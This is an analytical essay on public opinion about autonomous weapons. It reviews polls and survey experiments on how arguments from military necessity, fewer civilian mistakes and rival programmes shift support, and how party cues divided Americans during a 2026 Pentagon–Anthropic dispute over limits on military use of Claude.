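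In the last of its polls, Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. Sixty-six percent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42 percent that they might fail technically and 24 percent that they would be illegal. Since 61 percent of all respondents were opposed, roughly 40 percent of the total gave the first, moral reason, which is close to the share of Americans who told Carpenter that they were strongly opposed.

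Neither figure shows how many of these people would stay opposed after hearing the government's arguments. Some who chose the moral reason also chose technical failure, and they may not know which objection matters more to them. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that polls often find opposition while American experiments find that support depends on context, which raises doubts about how strong the moral objection is.

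### People without a settled view

Many people have never thought about autonomous weapons before a pollster asks. Political scientists call an answer that someone makes up on the spot a "non-attitude." These answers count as much as firm opinions in a published percentage.

The wording of a survey question can make the difference between a nearly even split over a weapon and a large majority against it, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 40 people in 100 firmly oppose a weapon, 15 firmly support it and 45 have no view. If the survey offers "don't know" and all 45 choose it, opposition is 40 percent. If the survey does not offer it, and the wording leads two-thirds of the 45 to object, opposition is 70 percent. If a friendlier wording leads two-thirds of them to approve and the rest to object, opposition is 55 percent.

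In some countries, many people have no view. Jungherr and colleagues let respondents answer "cannot assess", and the share who did so on military AI ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. France also had the highest share of undecided people in the 2021 Ipsos report, at 30 percent. People find general principles easier to judge than specific systems. In the United States, 22 percent did not rate the autonomous defence system, but only 7 percent gave no answer on whether machines should ever decide about life and death.

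Leaving these people out probably makes the weapons look more popular than they are. Across the nine countries, those who rated none of the six uses were more likely to oppose lethal autonomy on principle and to see little benefit in AI. They were also more likely to be older, female and less educated. Carpenter found something similar in the comments of people who had answered "not sure". Many leaned towards caution. Such people have no worked-out position, but the first thing that comes to mind is a reason to say no. One respondent wrote that the weapons sounded like "the terminator in real life", and thirteen years later a Minnesota truck driver brought up the same film when the Associated Press asked him about AI.

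People can answer confidently without having a settled opinion. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, reports that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. As more people use AI, fewer may say "don't know" about AI weapons, even if they understand them no better.

Asking the same people again some months later is the best way to find out how many have a settled view. The Ipsos polls compare national percentages, which can stay the same even when many people change their minds in opposite directions. Jungherr and colleagues questioned each person only once.

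## How arguments from military necessity change support for autonomous weapons

A government that announced wider AI autonomy would give reasons for it, whereas most polls on autonomous weapons give none. In some surveys, researchers have told people that the weapons work better, keep soldiers out of danger or make fewer mistakes, or that other countries are building them. Nearly all of these claims raise support, though by very different amounts. Most are milder than a full necessity argument, because a weapon can be better than the alternatives without being the only acceptable choice.

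### Better weapons and safer troops

Carpenter's 2013 survey found that a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how much such opposition depended on people not having heard arguments for the weapons. He told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops. He also told some that the weapons were more effective than other weapons, and others that they were not. Support rose when people heard that the weapons would protect troops or work better.

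In Horowitz's survey, 48 percent of respondents who heard no argument opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Carpenter, who reviewed Horowitz's data, pointed out that 50 percent were still strongly opposed after reading that the weapons were both necessary and highly effective. Because that exceeds the 48 percent opposed without any argument, the two figures presumably come from different questions, perhaps one about developing the weapons and one about using them. They can't show how far opinion moved, but they do suggest that many people remained opposed. Horowitz surveyed people who were easy to recruit (a convenience sample), so these percentages are not precise estimates of national opinion.

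Protecting troops is a better argument for unmanned weapons than for autonomous ones, because the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is already far from the fighting. To justify taking the decision away from the pilot, a government would need another argument, such as that the enemy was jamming the radio link or that a human would react too slowly.

Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, gave people in Japan a case much more favourable to autonomous weapons, asking them to imagine directing a battle in an enemy city. Sending soldiers would cause 10 casualties on their own side, 100 among enemy soldiers and 100 among enemy civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would cause none on their own side and 100 in total on the enemy's.

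Arai and Matsumoto expected people to be reluctant to use autonomous weapons and found the opposite. This is not very surprising, since the weapons cut total casualties in the scenario from 210 to 100. Civilian casualties influenced people's choices more than military ones did, and there was some sign that people were more willing to use the weapons in defence of Japan itself. Respondents showed no preference for remote-controlled weapons over autonomous ones, but each person answered both versions and may have wanted to be consistent. The researchers kept only 445 of 1,200 responses after checking, among other things, that people had understood what an autonomous weapon is, so the results describe unusually attentive respondents.

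American supporters of autonomous weapons seem to think less about foreign civilians than about protecting troops and national security. Only a few supporters in Carpenter's survey mentioned civilians abroad, she reported in Good Authority. Many of those who disliked the idea of a campaign for a ban said that only the military should make such decisions, according to *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013). A government could therefore keep its supporters by talking about soldiers' lives. Opponents seem to respond more to evidence about mistakes.

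### Fewer mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) tested this argument on 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read that their country had joined a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander could attack the camp with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program would choose for the other. Both drones would keep the force's own troops out of danger but might kill civilians by mistake. Participants then said which drone they preferred.

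The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the story. Four versions differed only in the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The fifth gave both drones the same risk and added that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing.

Only 7 percent of people who read nothing about the relative risk chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka give the differences between versions as odds ratios, which the last column of the table converts to shares. The odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who chose the other one, so the starting odds were 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying these by the ratios gives the odds for the other versions. In the version where the autonomous drone was somewhat safer, the odds were 0.075 × 2.01 × 10.24, or about 1.55, which is a share of 1.55 / 2.55, or 61 percent.

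| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Same for both drones | 2.01 | about 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 1.24 | about 66% |

Nearly all of the change in support came when the autonomous drone went from being as risky as a human-piloted one to being somewhat safer. A bigger safety advantage made no clear further difference, and about a third of people still wanted a human pilot.

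These shares probably overstate how many people would accept such a weapon. Participants who answered "neither" still had to pick one of the drones, and the researchers did not ask whether participants wanted a lasting change in policy. The story also presented the risk figures as facts from earlier operations. In a real war, the figures would come from the government that wanted the weapon, and its critics would dispute them.

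The government would also be contradicting what many people already believe. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 300 Americans the version without risk figures and asked them to estimate the chance of a mistake. On average, they put it at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Even people who thought the risks were about equal were more likely to prefer the piloted drone. Nobody in the experiment saw the autonomous drone make a mistake, but a publicised one could quickly undo the effect of good statistics, because earlier psychological research suggests that people forgive errors by humans more readily than errors by machines.

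Promising that officers would be accountable made no clear difference. This is odd because in another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the drone, and only 8 of the 216 people who got no information about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Perhaps respondents assumed that somebody would answer for the deaths anyway, or did not believe the promise. President Trump's order of June 2026 keeps commanders accountable for AI systems, but on this evidence that assurance would win over few opponents.

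Concern for human dignity mattered in a more limited way. Lushenko (2025) recounts in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that campaigners have warned that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points". A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 836 of the same participants questions such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. Those more concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but this link disappeared among participants who had read that it was safer for civilians.

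In the larger survey, 41 percent said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, but 71 percent saw no difference in dignity. Many people apparently feel that something is wrong with a machine deciding to kill, but they don't describe it in terms of dignity, as campaigners and philosophers do. Opponents of wider autonomy might do better to talk about compassion, which several participants mentioned unprompted, or to dispute the government's figures on mistakes.

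The Nigerian story does not show whether people would react differently outside the United States, or to a war against another state. Earlier experiments often used terrorist targets, which may have made any weapon more acceptable. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore compared the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries, and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

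This last experiment suggests that a government would gain little support by describing its enemy as especially wicked. That fits the other evidence, since people mainly object that the machine will hit the wrong target, and the enemy's wickedness doesn't make that less likely. But the questionnaire only described "an aggressive state", so the experiment can't show how people would respond if an enemy had just bombed their own city.

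### Rivals and allies

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans about the argument that senior defence officials make most often, that the country must not fall behind. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 48 percent opposed developing autonomous AI weapons for use in conflicts with other countries and 39 percent supported it. When asked to suppose that other countries developed the weapons first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), which gives the sample as 3,128 adults, reports that strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 percent.

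Opposition to the weapons fell from 48 to 32 percent, a net loss of a third of the original opponents. The share of people who took neither side hardly changed, from 13 to 15 percent, so the argument did not work mainly by winning over the undecided.

Neither account says that Gallup assigned the two questions at random, and both suggest that everyone answered one and then the other. If so, the 14-point rise in support is not an experimental result. People who have just opposed the weapons may take the condition added to the second question as a hint that a different answer is expected, which would exaggerate the effect. Others may repeat their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves, which would understate it.

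The condition was also not new to most respondents. In the same survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. Many of the people who opposed the weapons must already have believed that rivals were working on military AI, yet they gave that belief much weight only when the question mentioned it. Zaller's model predicts this, because it holds that people answer from whatever considerations are on their minds. A government at war could keep this consideration on people's minds by constantly mentioning rivals.

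In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the argument itself has an effect. In an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans, they told some respondents that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support rose whether those countries were rivals or allies. DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that concern for security can override opposition to weapons that many people regard as taboo.

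The result for allies does not fit that conclusion easily, since British or French drones do not threaten the United States. Perhaps people took an ally's programme as a sign that the technology was inevitable. Or they may have thought that weapons built by friendly democracies could not be so bad. Kertzer and Zeitzoff found that people move towards the views of their fellow citizens, and something similar may happen with friendly countries. If so, a government might win support without frightening anyone by pointing out that its allies had already widened autonomy. It would also lose support if those allies condemned the change.

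People who accept the argument about rivals may still not want the weapons used. Gallup asked about development, as did DiGiuseppe and colleagues, and a person can support development as insurance. In the early 2026 poll for ITIF, few Americans wanted AI-controlled weapons deployed. Fifty-four percent were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, and 53 percent about other nations using military AI against the United States. Because the two concerns are about equally common, reminding people of rivals may be enough to win support for building a weapon but not for letting it attack without a person's approval.

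### The dispute between Horowitz and Carpenter

Michael Horowitz and Charli Carpenter disagree about what these shifts in opinion mean. Campaigners for a ban have appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that invokes the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. They argue that if most people abhor autonomous weapons, using them may already be unlawful. Horowitz thought it was too early to say so, because his experiments had shown that opposition depended on context.

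Carpenter replied that Horowitz had given people reasons to approve and no reasons to object. His scenarios never had the weapons malfunction or kill civilians indiscriminately, though people had raised both fears in her own survey. She also thought he was measuring the wrong thing, because conscience holds people back when something looks useful. In a comment under his reply, she wrote that he had asked people to think only about short-term military necessity and to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

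Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had left out a version in which the weapons performed worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them and he expected such a version to increase their opposition. He wanted to know whether that opposition could withstand the arguments that politicians were likely to make. He said that if people had ignored the promise of protecting American troops, that would have been especially strong evidence that their opposition was firm.

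He also argued that no survey question is neutral, including Carpenter's. Someone who dislikes all weapons will say she opposes autonomous ones, even if the autonomy doesn't bother her. The later drone experiment largely resolves this worry, which was reasonable in 2016. Both options in that experiment were armed drones, and 93 percent of people who read nothing about the relative risk chose the one with a pilot, so they were objecting to the autonomy.

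Horowitz's method is more realistic for forecasting public opinion in wartime, because a government at war will repeat one-sided reasons and will not wait for people to explain their feelings in their own words. Carpenter's argument about law is stronger, since a person who sets aside an objection because the country is in danger may still hold it and return to it when the danger passes.

Her criticism also applies much more to some arguments than to others. Wanting to protect one's own soldiers or keep up with a rival is mostly a matter of national interest, although caring for soldiers is not immoral. But someone who accepts an autonomous drone because it will kill fewer villagers is making a moral judgment that the villagers' lives matter more than who, or what, chooses the target. Preferences shifted much more when the autonomous drone became safer than they did in Gallup's question about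 rivals, so a good part of the change in these studies seems to come from moral reasoning.

Asking people about breaking the rules may itself weaken their attachment to them. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, found that Americans understood the laws of war less well after a survey asked whether they would prefer a war crime. If a few questions can have this effect, months of official argument might have a larger one. Questions can also reduce support for breaking the rules. In related experiments that OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* describes, support for an unlawful strike dropped when people merely heard questions about law and ethics. Critics of a new weapon might therefore reduce support for it just by getting journalists to ask whether it is legal.

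### When people hear both sides

Most of these experiments gave people one side of the case. In experiments from 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to opposing arguments on other subjects. Equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving people close to the view that their own values suggested. How strong an argument seemed mattered more than how often people heard it, and a weak argument could backfire when paired with a strong opposing one.

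The effect of hearing both sides depended on timing. In later experiments, including one about the Patriot Act, Chong and Druckman let days or weeks pass between the opposing arguments. Many people then sided with the argument they had heard most recently, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. People who had formed a firm opinion at the start were harder to persuade.

A wartime government would make its announcement first and might face no criticism for some days, since criticism is often delayed in a crisis. Its advantage would fade unless it kept making the case, so critics who spoke up a month later could have more influence than one would expect after such a late start. Orders to widen autonomy take effect at once, though, and by then the weapons might already have been in use for weeks.

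The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has come closest to presenting the full debate over autonomous weapons to the public. In the summer of 2025, it briefed 1,202 Americans on a proposed treaty that would ban the weapons. Under the treaty, AI could still find and lock on to a target, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. Respondents then read arguments that experts on each side had reviewed, and rated how convincing each one was. The table gives the results from the program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in percent and in the order respondents read the arguments.

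| Argument | Side | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapons are too risky, and a swarm could attack a city | For the treaty | 48 | 81 |
| They will be more accurate and keep soldiers safe, and countries that don't obey the treaty will gain an advantage | Against | 22 | 60 |
| Existing law already forbids weapons that can't tell civilians from enemy forces | Against | 24 | 64 |
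| Nobody will know how well they work until they are in battle | For the treaty | 34 | 74 |

After considering the arguments, 74 percent favoured the treaty and 26 percent opposed it. The argument with the 60 percent rating was closest to what a wartime government would say, since it combined better performance, safer troops and the danger from rivals. Most people found some merit in it, but most still supported the ban. The argument about existing law convinced 64 percent. Since only 26 percent opposed the treaty, at least 38 percent of the sample must have found that argument convincing and still favoured the treaty.

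People apparently gave the case for the weapons less weight than the case against them. Only about a fifth found the combined argument for them very convincing, while nearly half found the warning about swarms very convincing. Support was similar among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent) but lower among independents (63 percent).

The survey may still overstate the strength of this opposition. Before reaching the treaty, respondents had read many questions about harm from AI, including wrongful fraud accusations and fake videos. The last argument they read favored the treaty, which could matter if people give recent arguments more weight. Every respondent read the arguments before answering, so the results can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Support for the treaty had also been higher in 2024, at 81 percent, according to Program for Public Consultation's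 *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Fifty-three percent of Americans support building autonomous weapons if others do so first, while 74 percent favour a treaty against them. These positions are compatible because someone can want everyone to give up a weapon and still refuse to be the only one without it. A treaty would restrain rivals as well as the United States, and inspectors from a UN agency would check that members were complying. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found the same combination in their experiment, where news of foreign programmes raised support for the weapons but did not change support for international limits.

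Support for a treaty is therefore a poor guide to how many people would resist a wartime announcement. The government could say that the enemy had refused to sign, or had signed and cheated. People who wanted the treaty because it applied to everyone would then be the most likely to drop their opposition. Those who thought the weapons too dangerous in anyone's hands would have less reason to change their minds, but the Maryland survey had no question about which view people held.

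### What researchers have not yet tested

None of these studies tested an announcement by a real leader during a war. In the drone experiment the reassuring figures came from past operations, and in Gallup's question the rival was a premise, so respondents never had to decide whether to believe a president. The closest work on a leader's own words concerns the laws of war more generally. *Killing Machines* (2025), a book about Trump and military impunity, reports four experiments from a 2020 national survey, some of which used real video clips of him. Conservatives tended to care less than others about the laws of war, and the clips could widen that difference. The clips did not concern autonomous weapons, and a president loosening a familiar rule may not persuade people in the same way as one introducing a new weapon.

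Newer work has begun to examine fear of the enemy. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, a paper on the programme of an April 2026 conference, describes an experiment on how perceived threat affects Americans' judgments of moral responsibility for civilian deaths in AI-enabled war, but its published summary gives no results. Gallup surveyed 3,152 Americans in June 2026, some months into the war with Iran, but its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), has no figure on weapons to compare with those of 2025.

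The experiments also seem not to have tested the purest necessity argument, in which there is no human alternative. In the drone experiment the commander always had a piloted drone available, and in the Japanese one he could send soldiers. Real commanders may have neither option when the enemy jams the radio link or attacks too fast for human approval. A government could then say that insisting on human approval meant not firing at all. This should be more persuasive than saying that the machine is somewhat better, since people who prefer a human pilot could no longer have one. But critics could reply that some attacks are better not made, and no published experiment appears to have presented people with both claims.

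The experiments also do not show how long the effect of an argument lasts. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka went back to their participants after a month, but they asked only about dignity and did not check whether participants would still choose the same drone. A government that won support by promising fewer mistakes would depend on the weapon actually making fewer. An experiment could test this by giving people the favourable figures, waiting a few weeks, and then showing them a news report of an autonomous strike on a crowded market. If support returned to its starting level, the original gain would be of little use to a government facing a long war.

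## Party division in the 2026 Pentagon–Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disputed whether the company could set limits on military use of its technology. No leader announced wider AI autonomy, so the dispute only partly tests how people would react if one did. But President Trump and his supporters attacked Anthropic in partisan terms while pollsters were surveying the public, so the polls provide some rare non-experimental evidence of how party cues affect opinion on military AI.

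### What each side wanted

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about a later court opinion. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms.

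The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how the military uses technology. Its defenders added that the government considers mass surveillance of Americans illegal, so a contract limited to lawful uses already ruled it out. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* makes this case. The lawful-use argument is a fair reply on surveillance, at least for people who trust the government's reading of the law. It works less well for autonomous weapons, because American policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

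Anthropic said its limits were meant to prevent misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, PBS reports. Refusing put a large contract at risk, which should have made the company more believable. But the company also had something to gain, as the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Amodei's stance had won support from employees and could help recruit idealistic engineers.

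Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would force military contractors to cut ties with it. Fortune (2026) describes this as a label for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law, to make Anthropic let the military use its tools, according to Michigan Public (2026). The two threats seem inconsistent, since the label treats Claude as a danger to the military, while using the law would treat it as essential.

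Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The war with Iran began a day later.

Anthropic sued in March. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear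 the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Agreement in February, division in March

On February 25, the day after Hegseth met Amodei, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy institute. ITIF reports that 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans.

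Two weeks later the parties looked far apart. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters and asked whose side they took. Republicans chose Hegseth over Anthropic by 62 to 14 percent. Democrats chose Anthropic by 78 to 4, and independents by 60 to 17. Voters from military families also leaned towards Anthropic, by 44 to 35.

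Elite cues should produce this kind of party division. A Republican with no opinion about targeting software could have heard Trump call Anthropic "Leftwing" or read in the *Washington Examiner* that Amodei had donated to Kamala Harris. Change Research does not mention any Democratic politician in its description of the question, but Hegseth's name may have been enough to cue Democrats, since Berinsky argues that people can take a cue from a leader they oppose.

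The two polls used different questions and different respondents, so they do not show that anyone changed their mind. A person can want a human to make the final decision and also think that a software company should not write the military's rules, without contradiction. One Republican told Change Research that Anthropic was like a fork maker that forbids its customers to use its forks right-handed.

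The same survey shows that the company's rights complicated the matter. Asked a more general question, only 17 percent said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agrees. Yet 31 percent sided with Hegseth, so at least 14 percent of the sample took his side without choosing that rule. Hegseth's name may have drawn some of them. But the general question also included a compromise between the company and the military, which 23 percent chose, and some of those people may have chosen Hegseth when they had to pick a side.

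According to its summary of the question about the dispute, Change Research told respondents that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thinks AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. The summary mentions neither autonomous weapons nor surveillance. If the question left them out too, a Republican who had not followed the news could have backed Hegseth without knowing that the dispute involved weapons that choose their own targets.

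Many people had not followed the dispute. In the February survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about it, and only 12 percent had heard a lot. Napolitan News Service (2026) found on March 9 and 10 that 15 percent of registered voters were following news about the government's AI programs very closely and another 38 percent somewhat closely. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time after the refusal, but a small, enthusiastic part of the public can produce such a rise.

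Low awareness matters because, in Zaller's model, a cue affects only people who receive it. A pollster who names Hegseth gives respondents the cue along with the question. Their answers are useful for forecasting how people might divide once they learn who took which side, but they probably overstate how divided the public already was.

### Comparing similar questions

The parties disagreed on other questions in the February survey, some of which were closer to what pollsters asked in March. One was about using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government. In early March Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters whether the government should be able to compel companies to give the military unrestricted access to AI. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools or the military should be able to use them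 however it wants. Quinnipiac University Poll asked later in the month about the military using AI to select targets.

In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage who took the government's or military's side, and the number after it is the percentage against. The last column is Republican support for that side minus Democratic support.

| What people were judging | Dates in 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in support |
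|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | February 25 | 54 / 29 | 28 / 57 | 26 |
| Compelling unrestricted access for military operations | March 6–8 | 55 / 36 | 27 / 67 | 28 |
| The military using AI tools any way it wants | March 6–9 | 47 / 24 | 10 / 64 | 37 |
| Hegseth's side against Anthropic's | March 8–12 | 62 / 14 | 4 / 78 | 58 |
| The military using AI to select targets | March 19–23 | 56 / 27 | 20 / 72 | 36 |

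The two questions about compulsion are the most alike, and the gap between the parties is nearly the same on both. In the roughly nine days between the polls, Trump denounced Anthropic, Hegseth blacklisted it and the country went to war. Either the cues had already had most of their effect by February 25, when Hegseth's ultimatum was public, or Republicans and Democrats differed from the start over how far to trust this administration with such powers. In both cases, the contrast between 81 percent agreement in February and a 58-point gap in March exaggerates how much opinion moved.

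Another comparison suggests a larger change. In February, Republicans who had heard of the dispute were almost evenly split over penalising Anthropic, with 44 percent calling it necessary for national security and 39 percent calling it government overreach. In March, Republicans sided with Hegseth over Anthropic by 48 points. Some of the increase from February's five-point lead may well be a response to Trump's attack on the company. But the February figures exclude Republicans who had not heard of the dispute, and a person can side with Hegseth and still think the penalty excessive.

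Events can't easily explain why the parties divided so much more in the Change Research poll than in the Data for Progress poll, since the fieldwork overlapped by a day. The most obvious difference is that Change Research named Hegseth and Anthropic. If the names did cause the wider division, they did so mainly by shrinking the minority in each party. Republican support for the government's side was only seven points higher with the names, but Republican opposition was 22 points lower, and the share of Republicans who took neither side was 24 percent instead of about 10. Some Republicans may dislike the weapons but refuse to side with a company that Trump has attacked, and so say they aren't sure.

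The polls' wording also differed in other ways. Data for Progress told people that the Department of War wanted to keep its advantage over China and Russia, and that some companies objected to weapons that kill without human approval. Hearing about such weapons may have led some Republicans to object, regardless of who wanted them. Because the names and the description of the weapons changed together, comparing the polls cannot separate their effects. A survey experiment that varied only the names could isolate the effect of the names.

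Anthropic's two limits also drew different reactions. Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported compelling access for military operations but opposed it, by 52 to 40 percent, for analyzing citizens' personal data. Some of Anthropic's supporters in the Change Research poll may therefore have cared mainly about surveillance at home, and might not object to a policy that affected only people abroad.

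The war with Iran also makes the party split harder to interpret. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that 85 percent of Republicans supported the war and 89 percent of Democrats opposed it. People asked about the military that month had reason to think of the war, and partisans may have been repeating their view of it.

Several of the polls had sponsors that had taken a position on the dispute. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, released the Data for Progress results under the headline *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). ITIF referred in its memo to the department's "threats and ultimatums". But Republicans and Democrats also took opposite sides in the Economist/YouGov poll, which no advocacy group sponsored, so the sponsors may have affected the totals but did not create the party division.

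### Support for human control during the dispute

The clearest evidence that the dispute left some agreement intact comes from another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8, a week after Trump's order. Seventy-three percent said that military policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target. About one in eight said that it should not, and the rest were unsure. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) discloses that the group's president had joined a letter asking Congress to investigate the supply-chain label. The survey questions also lean towards caution. Even so, the result is close to the 79 percent who, in February, wanted a human to make the final decision.

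The published results have no party breakdown, but they limit how many Republicans could have opposed requiring human approval. The sample had 722 Republicans, and 276 people of any party opposed the requirement. If all 276 were Republicans, which is very unlikely, they would make up 38 percent of the Republicans sampled. In the same week, 62 percent of Republicans in another sample sided with Hegseth. If the two samples are comparable, at least 24 percent of Republicans sided with him without opposing the requirement, so their support for him cannot count as support for autonomous weapons.

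Opinion was less firm than the 73 percent suggests. When the same survey asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life in war, 29 percent agreed, more than twice the share who opposed requiring human approval. The word "ever" prompts people to imagine an exception, and a government arguing from necessity would be describing such an exception.

People were also unsure what the government should do about a company that refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Forty-one percent wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards. Twelve percent would have required the company to allow those uses, 16 percent would have banned it from doing business in the United States, and 31 percent did not know.

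The dispute does not seem to have made AI as a whole a party issue. In the autumn AP-NORC poll that found wide support in both parties for human control of AI, few people thought either party was better at handling the technology (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's performance on the issue. If he argued that wider AI autonomy in war was necessary, he would be addressing a public that mostly distrusts him on AI, though his own party's voters might still follow him.

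### If Democratic leaders agreed

The Change Research figures help to show how much the opposition's position matters. Assume that 30 percent of the public are Republicans, 30 percent are Democrats and 40 percent are independents, and that each group supports a government policy as much as it supported Hegseth. Total support is then:

0.30 × 62 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.40 × 17 = 18.6 + 1.2 + 6.8 = 26.6 percent

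If leading Democrats endorsed the policy and their voters came to support it as strongly as Republicans do, Democrats would contribute 18.6 points instead of 1.2, and total support would be 44 percent. For a majority, the government would also need more than 32 percent of independents. Republicans and Democrats together would supply 37.2 points, leaving 12.8 of the 50 to come from independents, and 12.8 / 0.40 is 32.

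| Support among Democrats | Total support if independents stay at 17 percent | Independents' support needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.6 | 75.5 |
| 33 | 35.3 | 53.8 |
| 62 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

The middle row may be more realistic. Moving Democrats from 4 to 62 percent would be a rise of 58 points, and even the Republican activists who followed Nixon on wage controls moved by only 45. But Democrats may have scored so low partly because they were reacting to Hegseth. The rise would be much smaller if it started from the 27 percent of Democrats who accepted compulsion in the Data for Progress poll.

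The result also depends on how many people count as independents. Voters in the Data for Progress sample were 40 percent Republican, 37 percent Democratic and 22 percent independent or from other parties. Applying that mix to Change Research's figures by party gives about 30 percent for Hegseth and 48 percent for Anthropic, close to its overall results of 31 and 47 percent. With the same mix, an endorsement that brought Democrats level with Republicans would produce 52 percent support even if no independents changed their minds.

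In practice, independents would probably move as well, because they would hear prominent people from both parties defending the policy and few attacking it. Losing Republicans would have the opposite effect. With the 30–30–40 split, each ten-point fall in Republican support lowers overall support by three points, so a government that won over Democrats could still miss a majority if its own party had doubts. This calculation does not predict support for autonomous weapons, because its starting figures measure which side people took in the dispute.

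### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The military used AI to find targets throughout the first weeks of the war with Iran, but only one survey appears to have asked Americans about it directly. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers between March 23 and April 3, and the firm sorted the answers into categories. One question included the military's count of the targets that AI had helped identify in Iran, at a pace that would not have been possible without it. Support was the most common view, but the firm gives no percentage for it and no breakdown by party.

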